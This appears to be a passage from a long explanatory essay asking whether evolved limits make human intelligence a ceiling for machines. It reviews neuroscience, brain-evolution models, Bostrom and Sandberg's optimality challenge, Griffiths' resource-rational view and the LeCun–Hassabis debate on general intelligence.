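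Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators calculated where this becomes unworkable. At a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, he told Scientific American, axons become "impossibly noisy". The thinnest axons in the brain probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second. This is the firmest of the four limits, because it comes from the physics of the channels rather than a comparison of species. However, it is only a limit on how thin an axon can be, and we can't infer from it how well a brain can think.

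A commenter in *LINK: “The Limits of Intelligence”*, a forum thread about Fox's article, asked why the same reasons wouldn't apply to a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees have the same kinds of neurons and ion channels as we do, so someone who knew only about the four trade-offs could have argued that no primate would ever be much smarter than a chimpanzee. The trade-offs explain why improvement is difficult, but not how much more is possible. Laughlin doubts that brains have a hard limit like the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead.

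### Gains in one ability that cost another

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig look for similar trade-offs in behaviour. In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), they ask why evolution hasn't already produced the improvements in thinking that some drugs and genes can bring. For example, mice with extra copies of a certain receptor in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, learn better than ordinary mice, yet this small change didn't spread through natural populations. Hills and Hertwig answer that such a change usually has a drawback, either in the same task or in a different one.

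Attention is their example of an ability that becomes harmful in excess. Suppose that the payoff from a task after t seconds of work is 1 − e^(−0.6t), so that it rises quickly at first and then levels off, and that switching to a new task takes 5 seconds. The average payoff per second is then

(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5).

Someone who gives up after one second earns 0.075 per second. The best time to switch is after about 2.9 seconds, which earns 0.104 per second. Persisting for 10 seconds earns only 0.067, and persisting for 20 seconds earns 0.040. A drug that lengthens concentration would help someone who gives up too early but harm someone who already switches at the best time.

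In some drug trials, only the lower-scoring participants improved. In one experiment, modafinil, which increases alertness, improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped low scorers on a word-association task and made high scorers worse.

In other cases, a gain in one ability comes with a loss elsewhere. Solomon Shereshevsky, whom the psychologist Alexander Luria studied for decades, had a seemingly limitless memory but had trouble remembering faces, because every change of expression made them look different to him. People with a large working memory do well on many tests but often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. High doses of caffeine can cause anxiety and loss of fine motor control.

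The examples vary in strength. Shereshevsky is a single case, and failing to hear your name while concentrating on something else hardly seems like a defect. Hills and Hertwig also cite a 2006 proposal that genes behind several inherited diseases among Ashkenazi Jews raise intelligence. Many geneticists attribute the frequency of these diseases to chance in a population that was once very small, and there is little direct evidence that the genes affect intelligence.

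The positive correlation between mental abilities that Spearman described is compatible with trade-offs between those abilities, even though trade-offs alone would lead us to expect a negative correlation. Richer people tend to have both larger houses and better cars, although anyone on a fixed budget who spends more on a house has less left for a car. Similarly, people may differ in health or in how many harmful mutations they carry, and these differences could raise or lower all their abilities together even though each brain still faces trade-offs.

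Hills and Hertwig consider a drug-enhanced "supermind" extremely unlikely, but they don't claim that the human mind is the best possible. They say that natural selection produces the best outcome available under particular constraints, and that whether an enhancement is good or bad depends on the person and the environment. The adaptive optimum of a trait for a forager can therefore be too low for a mathematician.

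### A model of when large brains pay

The disadvantages of a large brain alone can't explain why human brains tripled in size over about four million years while those of other apes did not. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) investigates which benefits would produce a brain the size of ours.

Their mathematical model follows a population of females, each of whom divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. The main inputs are measurements of the energy needed to grow and maintain these tissues. The brain uses some of its energy to learn and remember skills, which help her overcome challenges and so obtain more energy. The researchers chose a mix of four kinds of challenge, and the model calculated which pattern of growth would evolve. They repeated this for every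 possible mix, in small steps, and looked for the one that produced adults with brains and bodies closest to ours.

| Challenge | Example | Share in the best fit for humans | Effect of a larger share on brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Finding food alone | 60% | Larger |
| Cooperative | Finding food with a partner | 30% | Smaller |
| Between groups | Two people against two others | 10% | Generally smaller |
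| Between individuals | Outwitting one other person | 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on how skill pays off |

With this mix, the model produces an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with an observed average of 1.31 kilograms for women. It also roughly matches the observed timing of childhood, adolescence and adulthood.

The percentages are shares of the challenges that people face, not shares of the credit for our large brains. Cooperation makes up 30% of these challenges, but in the model it makes brains smaller, because people can rely on a partner's skills instead of spending energy on their own. Competition can start an arms race, but as everyone's brain grows, getting energy from rivals becomes so hard that growing a large brain or body is no longer worthwhile, and the best strategy is to reproduce early.

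Ecological challenges produce a human-sized brain only if returns to learning diminish weakly, so that further learning continues to bring in more food. If they diminish strongly, the first few skills bring most of the benefit, and a larger brain isn't worth the extra energy it uses. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could keep returns from diminishing strongly, since someone born into a group with a lot of accumulated knowledge always has something useful left to learn.

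The anthropologist Richard McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, praised the method for making precise predictions that can fail. But he pointed out that the model doesn't include culture itself, so its link with culture is speculative, and that some results depend on details such as how skill translates into reproductive success. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) counts 26 parameters in the model. Many come from measurements, but the researchers chose others by hand or adjusted them until the growth curves roughly matched. They also selected the mix of challenges to produce the close fit to adult brain size, which makes that fit less impressive.

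A better test is whether the model correctly predicts things it wasn't fitted to, and here the results are mixed. In later versions, which simulate evolution step by step, the path to modern humans agrees fairly well with the fossils. But Neanderthal brains reach full size too early, and the brains of *Homo ergaster*, an earlier species, swing between very large and very small, which González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call unrealistic.

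In later versions of the model, González-Forero found that selection acts directly on the number of mature egg follicles, not on brain size. Brains grow larger because the same genetic changes tend to increase both. On this account, the large human brain is a by-product of selection for fertility. However, the model rules out direct selection for intelligence by assuming that survival is constant and that fertility depends directly only on follicles. A version in which intelligent people survive longer could give a different result.

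The result shows that a useful organ that consumes a lot of energy can evolve without selection acting on it directly. In the simulation, brains even end up slightly larger than is best for reproduction. A sceptic who treats human intelligence as a finely adjusted optimum is therefore relying on one of several hypotheses about how it evolved.

### Rival explanations of brain growth

Most other researchers compare living species, and their results conflict. According to the social brain hypothesis, primates evolved large brains to keep track of allies and rivals in their groups. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that diet and other ecological factors consistently predict brain size in primates, although they also found some support for an effect of social life. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*,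 concluded that both played a role. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* contradicts González-Forero and Gardner. It describes the evidence for ecology as relatively weak and population density as much more important than climate.

The answer may depend on which part of the brain researchers measure. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* uses the distance a species travels each day to estimate how hard its food is to find, and population density to estimate how complicated its social life is. Distance predicted whole-brain size better than density did, but the two mattered about equally for the frontal pole, an area at the very front of the brain.

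Such comparisons can't easily separate causes from effects. If species with large brains live in large groups, group life may have favoured larger brains, or larger brains may have made large groups possible. Human evolution also happened only once, and its causes may have differed from those in other primates.

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) propose in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* that selection favoured brains that could store and manage more information, whether people worked it out themselves or learned it from others. A larger brain is more useful when there is more to learn, and people with larger brains can add to what the group knows. If this is right, the brain size that selection favoured rose as culture accumulated.

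Culture might also have lowered the optimum later. Fox suggests that sharing knowledge may have reduced the pressure for individuals to be smart, which resembles Miles's argument that selection stopped favouring intelligence once people lived in very large groups. Supporters of this idea often cite evidence that human brains have shrunk in the last few thousand years. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the decline to about 3,000 years ago and suggested that shared knowledge caused it. But Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the same data in 2022 and found no such decline.

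González-Forero and Gómez-Robles accept that brains have shrunk recently. Their simulation also produces a decrease, but only of about 20 grams, starting some 180,000 years ago, long before farming or cities. Even a real decline wouldn't show that people had become less intelligent, because brain size is a poor guide to intelligence among species as similar as modern humans and Neanderthals. In the figures that González-Forero and Gardner use, the average Neanderthal woman's brain weighed 1.44 kilograms, about 10% more than a modern woman's.

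## Whether an evolved optimum is a ceiling for machines

The costs of a large brain suggest an argument for the ceiling claim. Written out in full, it has four steps:

1. Natural selection adjusted human intelligence to our ancestors' bodies and way of life.
2. Once intelligence reached its adaptive optimum, more of it would have cost our ancestors more than it brought them.
3. Human intelligence is therefore close to the best possible.
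4. Machines therefore can't become much more intelligent than people.

Sceptics seldom spell out the argument this way, but Kelly asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" The first two steps don't establish that humans are the limit, though they may seem to support it. They are uncertain, since our large brains may partly be a by-product of selection for something else. Even if both are true, the third step infers that human intelligence is the best possible from its being the best under these constraints, and that inference needs its own support.

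Some of Kelly's other observations count against the idea that an evolved optimum is a ceiling. He points out that every species alive today is equally evolved, because the ancestors of bacteria and cockroaches have reproduced successfully for as long as ours have. If chimpanzees and humans are both at their adaptive optimum for intelligence, but at different levels, at least one of those optima is not a ceiling.

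Kelly also notes that flapping wings inspired the inventors of aircraft, who ended up with propellers and fixed wings, a way of flying that no animal uses. Few birds fly much faster than 100 kilometres an hour in level flight, while an airliner cruises at about 900. A bird's wings may be close to the best for an animal that has to grow them and power them with food, but nobody could have worked out an aeroplane's top speed from that.

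On Kelly's question, Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or near a limit, and equally little reason to suppose that any limit is far above us. Walsh, a computer scientist, doubts that there will be runaway exponential growth in machine intelligence, but he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. To argue from evolution that the ceiling is nearby, a sceptic has to show either that machines face the same constraints as brains or that relaxing those constraints wouldn't improve thinking much.

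### How the optimum moves when costs fall

A toy model shows how much depends on the costs. The functions in it are illustrative and don't come from measurements. Let s be the size of a mind in some unit of computing capacity. Suppose that its benefit is b·ln(s), so that every doubling of size adds the same amount, and that its cost is c·s. The net benefit is then

b·ln(s) − c·s.

A small increase in size raises the benefit by b/s and the cost by c per unit of added size. Growth increases the benefit minus the cost until b/s falls to c, so the best size is s = b/c. For example, with b = 10 and c = 1, the best size is 10 and the benefit is about 23.

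Now suppose the cost per unit falls to a thousandth of its earlier value. The best size becomes 1,000 times as large, or 10,000. The benefit rises by b·ln(1,000), or about 6.9b, from 23 to 92. Total spending doesn't change, because c·s equals b at both optima. A designer who faced the lower cost would therefore build a mind far larger than the old optimum on the same budget.

But a thousandfold increase in size has brought only four times the benefit, so a sceptic can accept that the optimum moves and still expect a modest gain. The gain depends on how quickly the returns to size diminish. The table compares three possibilities, with b and c set in each case so that the best size starts at 10.

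| Benefit of a mind of size s | Best size after a thousandfold fall in cost | New benefit compared with the old |
|---|---|---|
| b·(1 − 1/s), which never reaches b | 32 times as large | 1.1 times |
| b·ln(s) | 1,000 times as large | 4 times |
| b·√s | 1,000,000 times as large | 1,000 times |

The first row illustrates a nearby ceiling, because a mind of size 10 already gets 90% of the greatest possible benefit. Walsh gives a similar example in which each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before. If the first improvement adds half of the starting intelligence, the system never exceeds double its starting level, however many times it improves.

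All three minds stop growing at the same size when thinking takes a lot of resources. Someone who knew only that selection had stopped at 10 couldn't tell which row of the table described the world. So even a perfectly tuned evolved optimum is weak evidence about the ceiling. It shows where the next increase stopped bringing a net benefit, but not what much larger increases would bring if they took few resources.

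Whether a gain seems modest also depends on the scale used to measure it. If each doubling of computing power adds 50 points to a chess program's rating, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, adds 500 points. The new version would then be favored over the old one by about 18 to 1.

A thousandfold fall in cost is plausible for computers. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold fall would take five years. They leave open whether capabilities would grow in proportion to computing power, whether each further step would take exponentially more of it, or whether the truth lies somewhere in between.

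### Why we didn't evolve to be smarter

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turn the second step of the argument into a test for proposed improvements to people, such as drugs and genetic changes. They call it the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would make us better, why didn't we evolve that way already? They take the question seriously because medicine often fails even to repair what evolution produced. Someone who proposes a change and can't answer the question should suspect a hidden drawback. They describe three kinds of answer that would meet the challenge.

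The trade-offs have changed since our ancestors' time. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, so a brain that used more energy would no longer put its owner at risk of starving. The demands on the brain have changed too. Writing is only about 5,500 years old, and hunter-gatherers seldom needed to count beyond five or ten, so selection has had little opportunity to adapt us to reading or algebra.

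Another possible answer is that people value something other than reproductive success. People use contraception, for example, because it prevents offspring. A gift for mathematics could likewise be worth having even if it would have reduced the number of children our ancestors raised. Bostrom and Sandberg add that anyone who gives this answer should be able to say how the change would have reduced reproduction. Otherwise, the unknown drawback might be a serious illness.

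The remaining answer is that evolution couldn't produce the improvement, or hadn't yet done so. Cells build with proteins in water, so no animal has diamond teeth or a titanium skeleton, however useful they might be. Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely that evolution could have produced high-performance silicon chips to assist the brain.

Evolution can also get stuck when every small change makes things worse. The human appendix may be an example. We would probably be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection can't gradually remove it. Selection is also slow. By their figures, a mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 members of a population to half.

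Bostrom and Sandberg were writing about changes to people, but all their answers also apply to machines, and most apply more strongly. A computer doesn't have to find food, fit through a birth canal or survive childhood. AI developers keep the versions that write better programs, whether or not the same traits would have helped our ancestors reproduce. They can also discard a design and start again, which natural selection can't do.

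Bostrom and Sandberg warn that it isn't enough to show that evolution couldn't use a particular material, because it might have reached the same result another way. Evolution could never have made a silicon chip, but it could in principle have made neurons faster by thickening their axons. The drawbacks of thicker axons explain why it didn't.

The other complication, which helps the sceptic more, is that Bostrom and Sandberg often rely on adjusting a working design being easier than creating one. Someone who alters a brain can be a much worse engineer than evolution and still succeed. AI developers have to build the whole mind, although training on human writing saves them some of the work. The evolutionary optimality challenge therefore gives no reason to think that a machine smarter than people is impossible, but meeting the challenge doesn't show that anyone knows how to build one.

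### Human methods as answers to human limits

Evolved limits may have affected both how people think and how well they think. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that many features we associate with intelligence are solutions to problems caused by limited time, computation and communication.

People have limited time to learn, since even a long life lasts less than a million hours. They also need to learn some things from few examples. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would be unlikely to survive near tigers. People therefore depend on inductive biases, which are tendencies to favour some conclusions over others before the evidence is conclusive. AI developers can often collect more data instead. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.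 Griffiths calculates that a person speaking without a break would need over 5,000 years to say that much.

By a common estimate, a child hears about 100 million words by the age of 13. GPT-3 needed thousands of times as much language and still made mistakes that a child wouldn't. If intelligence means learning a lot from little data, people were well ahead. Griffiths attributes part of this gap to evolution, because children inherit inductive biases that spare them some of the learning. He adds that machines will need to learn from small amounts of data in fields such as cosmology, where no more is available.

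People have limited computation, so they have to break problems into parts. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but computers need enormous tables to find the shortest solutions. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, with methods that fit in a short booklet and intermediate goals such as completing one side. These methods are excellent for a human brain, but they take more than twice as many moves as necessary.

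The third limit is that people can't copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths thinks this is why we need teaching, language, and institutions such as scientific journals that let knowledge outlive the people who discovered it.

Resource-rational analysis makes this way of explaining behaviour precise. A researcher first describes the problem a person faces, then lists the mental operations available and their costs. The next step is to calculate which strategy gives the best result after subtracting those costs, and to compare it with what people do. The formal version, which Griffiths calls rational metareasoning, chooses the computation c that maximises

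max_a E_c[u(x) | a] − cost(c).

Here u(x) is the value of outcome x, and E_c is the average value the thinker expects from action a after the computation. The thinker then takes the action with the highest expected value. Classical theories of rational choice leave out the last term, as if thinking used no time or other resources.

For example, suppose a driver can choose a route at random, spend two minutes with a map, or spend ten minutes comparing traffic reports. The map saves five minutes of driving on average, and the reports save eight. After subtracting the thinking time, the driver gains three minutes by using the map and loses two by using the reports. A resource-rational driver therefore uses the map and sometimes hits a traffic jam that the reports would have revealed. A navigation app can process the same reports in a second, so a driver who uses it saves nearly all of the eight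 minutes.

The driver made the best choice available, and the app still does better because cost(c) is different for the app. Even if psychologists proved that human thinking was perfectly resource-rational, that would show only that it was best for a thinker with our costs. They are a long way from proving it. A researcher who can choose the costs after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour look optimal, so the method is convincing only when other evidence fixes the costs in advance.

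Griffiths doesn't predict that human intelligence is a ceiling for machines. He expects AI systems that face different limits from humans to have a different kind of intelligence, and those that face the same limits to be more human-like. A space probe, for instance, shares some human limits because it has to act on its own with little power and slow communication. Most machines don't have to be self-contained, quick and general at once, as people do.

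### What digital systems escape

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence and expect each to grow as computers improve. The table compares them with the corresponding human limits.

| Limit on people | What a digital system can do |
|---|---|
| We read and speak slowly | Take in several books in seconds |
| Neurons have a fixed speed | Think faster, or along more lines at once, with more computing power |
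| Working memory is small | Hold far more in mind, and memorise large parts of the internet |
| A mind can't leave its brain | Move to a better computer, perhaps while running |
| Nobody can copy a person's skills | Make exact copies, including everything the original has learned |
| Experience passes on through teaching | Store and replay experience, or combine what many similar copies learn |

Unlike a person, an AI system can be copied exactly. A surgeon takes decades to train, and the skill is lost when the surgeon dies. A company that has trained one capable AI system can run as many copies as its computers allow, pause them and restore them from backups. But copying doesn't make any single copy smarter, and all the copies make the same mistakes.

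The researchers concede that digital machines have some disadvantages. Analogue computing, which represents quantities by continuously varying signals as the brain partly does, could in principle use less energy than digital computing. Digital systems also have to convert signals whenever they sense or act on the physical world. Experience may be harder to share than it seems, because observing another's decisions doesn't always show what would have happened after a different choice.

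Using more energy than a brain need not limit how intelligent a machine can become. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, about as much as 45 human brains. But at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it for a day costs about $2.50. Our ancestors had to forage for the energy their brains used, while a data centre can buy its energy from a power station.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss an objection by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. People take in and express information slowly compared with how much their brains process. Lawrence thinks this bottleneck forces us to form deep models of the world and of one another, since we have to get a lot out of a few words. A machine that exchanges data quickly may not need such models and so may never develop them. If he is right, a machine without this human limit could also lack a source of human intelligence. Genewein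 and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to give machines at least some of our abstractions, though they don't know whether it gives them enough. Engineers could also impose a bottleneck on a machine if it helped, whereas people can't remove theirs.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives". The qualification matters because several items on their list help a group of machines more than a single one. Their standard for superintelligence is also collective, since the system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. A sceptic could accept that large groups of fast, well-informed machines will outperform humanity and still maintain that no single machine will think much more deeply than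 a brilliant person.

### Language as a one-time step

The forum essay *How Smart Are Humans?* defends roughly that position. The most popular evidence that intelligence can exceed the human level is the gap between what humans and other animals achieve, but the essay argues that this comparison confuses intelligence with language.

Language lets people exchange complex ideas and build on the knowledge of earlier generations, which would be a huge advantage even for an ape of ordinary intelligence. Suppose humans have an inborn capacity for complex language that no other species has, but are otherwise only somewhat smarter than other primates. The essay suggests a factor of 1.5, although there is no scale to measure it. This could still explain why humans went to the Moon and orangutans didn't. But a species can acquire language only once, so nobody should count on a second leap of the same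 size, and AI systems might then become geniuses without becoming "AI gods".

Another forum essay, *Limits to Learning*, goes further, claiming that individual humans and chimpanzees differ little or not at all in intelligence. Several distantly related groups, including crows, parrots, elephants and dolphins, seem to have reached similar limits. On this account, humans exceeded those limits because we imitate one another so much that knowledge accumulates. Even counting to a hundred is a cultural invention that hardly anyone would come up with alone, and educated Romans used clumsy numerals for centuries without thinking of a better system.

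Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes. The children were far better at learning from others and communicating. But two-year-olds have most of their mental development ahead of them, so the result is weak evidence about adults.

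Apes raised among people don't develop the full range of human abilities. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. Gua matched or outperformed him in many ways but never learned to speak. In the 1970s another chimpanzee, Nim, learned about 125 signs, but his trainers eventually concluded that he was mostly imitating them rather than forming sentences. These cases rule out the idea that apes lack only exposure to human culture, but they don't show whether apes lack one special ability or a great deal of general intelligence.

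*Limits to Learning* has a harder time explaining why our ancestors' brains tripled in size, despite needing much more energy, if individual intelligence hardly changed. Its explanation is that larger artificial neural networks learn more from the same amount of data, and larger brains probably do too, which became useful once there was a culture to absorb. But if so, brain size does improve an individual's ability to learn, and a machine larger than a brain might learn even more.

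A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* responds to the claim that language was a one-time step. If our advantage comes from passing on knowledge, the commenter argues, machines should have a much larger one, because speech is slow and listeners misunderstand it, while copying a trained system loses nothing. The essay's writer agrees, and expects that AI systems left unchecked would end up with most of the power on Earth. But he doubts that their advantage would come from overwhelmingly better thinking.

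His reason is that the brain's algorithms may be close to Pareto-optimal, which means that any change that improved them in one respect, such as speed, would make them worse in another, such as accuracy or memory use. This could be true, because extracting knowledge from data is a computational task, and every such task has some minimum difficulty, however clever the algorithm. If the brain is already near that minimum on most of the tasks that matter, machines can improve on it only by using more memory, data and processing power, which people can count and control.

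This is the best version of the ceiling claim so far, because it would apply to machines as well as brains, but it is certainly false for some tasks. The Intel 4004, a 1971 processor designed for a desk calculator, had about 2,300 transistors and did arithmetic much faster and more reliably than a brain with 86 billion neurons. A sceptic can answer that arithmetic is a special case, and that the brain might still be close to the best possible at learning or planning.

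Another commenter argues, as Yudkowsky does, that evolution never fitted people for AI research, and cites the slow adoption of ReLU, a very simple rule for the output of an artificial neuron, as an example of how badly they do it. A 2000 paper in *Nature* described ReLU's advantages, but the field ignored it for about a decade. By 2015 nearly everyone was using ReLU. The essay's writer answers that any mind with limited time, memory, energy and data has to skim most of what it reads and will sometimes miss things that look obvious afterwards. That is true, but it doesn't show that a ten-year delay was the best anyone could do. Nobody has calculated how close the brain is to optimal for research or for most other complex work, so near-optimality remains a hypothesis.

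### Variation among people

People differ widely in intelligence, and *How Smart Are Humans?* accepts this. If human intelligence were at a ceiling, we would expect people to be bunched just below it, as adults are at noughts and crosses. In rich countries, where most twin studies took place, these studies attribute at least half of the variation in adult IQ to genetic differences. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared the genomes of about 270,000 people and found 205 regions associated with intelligence, nearly all with very small effects.

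Selection could have tuned average human intelligence to an optimum even though people vary. Mutations continually add differences that selection removes only slowly, so a population spreads out around its optimum and some people are above it. *why do people think humans are stupid* cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who was far more able than nearly everyone else and had no crippling social defects. One example is weak evidence that higher intelligence has no drawbacks, but larger studies also show no obvious one, at least in modern conditions. Among Scottish children who took an intelligence test in 1932, those with higher scores were more likely to be alive at 76.

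Even for humans, the evolutionary argument explains at most why the average person isn't smarter. Any ceiling on intelligence must be at least as high as the smartest human who has ever lived, and selection for the average gives no reason to expect the ceiling to be just above that level.

A simple calculation suggests that the human genome leaves room for improvement. Suppose that 1,000 genetic variants affect intelligence, each with an equal and independent effect, and that the favourable version of each is as common as the unfavourable one. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so the average person has 1,000 favourable copies out of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 22. Someone with all 2,000 would be about 45 standard deviations above the average, while the best of eight billion people would be only a little over 6 above it.

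The figure of 45 can't be taken literally, because the effects of genes probably don't keep adding up so far outside the observed range, and IQ has no meaning there. But selective breeding has taken other traits far beyond their original range. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised modern meat chickens on the same feed as a line left unselected since 1957. At eight weeks, the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. They are also prone to leg and heart problems, which farmers tolerate but wild birds would not survive. The old weight was an optimum for chickens that lived differently, and it was far below the heaviest a chicken could be.

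### The first species to build a civilisation

Bostrom makes a stronger version of the argument that the first species to found a civilisation is probably near the minimum intelligence needed. In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, he says that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we fill that role because we got there first, not because we are ideally suited to it.

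Fossils of *Homo sapiens* go back about 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and then arose independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years. This suggests that people had long been clever enough to farm but had lacked a suitable climate or enough accumulated knowledge. We may therefore be some way above the minimum. "Stupidest possible" is too strong, but a weaker form of the argument still holds, because nothing in this history suggests that our ancestors had reached the maximum either.

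It would be a coincidence if the ceiling on intelligence were just above the level needed for civilisation, so that the first species to reach that level was also near the ceiling. The level needed for civilisation depends on what it takes to farm, write and organise cities, while the ceiling depends on what any arrangement of matter can compute. Nobody has suggested a reason why the two should be close together. It would also be surprising if an animal whose brain runs on 15 watts, with neurons that send signals at roughly 100 metres a second, were near the ceiling.

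## Whether human intelligence is general

Kelly and Chollet both say that human intelligence is specialised. Most replies to them would hold even if that were true, but not everyone accepts it. In December 2025, two of the best-known AI researchers argued publicly about whether people have general intelligence at all.

### The argument between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks the phrase refers to human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised and says only seems general to us. His main example was chess, which he said people are terrible at because good play requires searching an enormous tree of possible moves and brains lack the memory and speed to do so. In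 a February 2025 talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had already said that Meta called its goal advanced machine intelligence instead of AGI because human intelligence is not general.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means doing well across all computable environments. Hassabis calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that human brains and large AI models both come close to this. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from. But unlike LeCun, he sees chess as evidence that human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 using brains that evolved for hunting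 and gathering.

LeCun replied in a post on 22 December that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing complete, meaning able to carry out any computation that a computer can, but said that such a person would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems. He compared this with a two-layer neural network, which can in theory approximate any function as closely as desired but would need an impractically large number of units for most interesting functions. This is why engineers use networks with many layers.

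By this point the two agreed that people could compute anything with unlimited resources, and that nobody has them. They still disagreed about whether "general" should describe what people could do with unlimited resources or what they can do with limited ones. Ability with limited resources matters more for comparing people with machines, since both have to get results in a limited time.

### Counting what a brain could compute

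LeCun's post also includes a calculation meant to show how specialised people are. He treats each of the roughly one million fibres in the optic nerve as a signal that is either on or off. A visual task is then a rule that assigns yes or no to every pattern of signals, such as yes to the patterns a tiger produces and no to the rest. He compares the number of possible rules with the number a brain could store.

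Two signals can form four patterns. A rule assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. In general, n signals form 2^n patterns and allow 2^(2^n) rules.

| Signals | Possible patterns | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10^301,030 | about 2^(10^301,030) |

The last row agrees with LeCun's figures. (In an older interview, transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, he put the number of rules at two to the power of a million, but that is only the number of patterns.)

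LeCun assumes that the brain has 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and allows 32 bits to describe each one. The total is 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so by this estimate a brain could store at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) different rules. The estimate may be too low, because 32 bits might describe the strength of a synapse but not which neurons it joins, and picking out one neuron from 10^11 takes about another 37 bits. But neither doubling the total nor any other realistic correction would change the conclusion, because the exponent for the brain has 16 digits and the exponent for the possible rules has more than 300,000.

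The arithmetic is right, but every machine has a limit of the same kind. With 3.2 × 10^15 bits, a brain could store an arbitrary rule for 51 signals, slightly more than the 49 squares in a 7-by-7 black-and-white grid. A machine with a trillion times as much storage could store one for 91 signals. Even a computer that stored one bit in every atom of the observable universe couldn't store one for 300, because 300 signals form about 10^90 patterns and there are only about 10^80 atoms. The arithmetic therefore shows that people aren't universal, but Hassabis never claimed they were. It can't show that people are narrower than the AI systems someone might build.

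Nearly all of these rules are also lists of random answers, because there are too few short descriptions for most rules to have one. Fewer than 2^1,000 descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than 2^1,000 rules can have one. LeCun argues that the rules look random because we can't comprehend them. In the interview he compares them with a gas, where we know the temperature and pressure but not the position and momentum of every molecule. The molecules might be moving in a strongly structured way that we aren't wired to perceive. This could be true of a particular gas, but the shortage of short descriptions means it can't be true of most rules. A fairer test of generality would measure how many of the rules with short descriptions people can learn, and nobody has worked that out.

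LeCun gives a better argument in the same interview. He imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information still reaches the brain. But neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, which works because neighbouring fibres normally carry signals from neighbouring points in the visual field. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

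Nobody has tried this on a person. People do adapt to goggles that turn the world upside down, but the goggles leave neighbouring points next to each other. In 2007 Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed that an algorithm can recover the layout of scrambled images by finding which pixels tend to vary together. If LeCun is right about the child, a human brain can't learn this task, even though it has plenty of structure and a fairly simple program can learn it.

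### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun et al., February 2026) proposes a different goal for AI research. It begins with two things people might mean when they call humans general. One is that an average educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that a person can specialise in anything, such as plumbing, medicine or chess. The paper argues that in both cases people define generality by what humans can do, then use that definition to conclude that humans are general.

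Goldfeder and colleagues think that evolution specialized humans in the skills they needed to survive in the physical world, and cite Moravec's paradox as evidence. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers easily reached adult level at intelligence tests and checkers but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that walking feels easy because evolution has refined it for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, and we do it slowly and badly.

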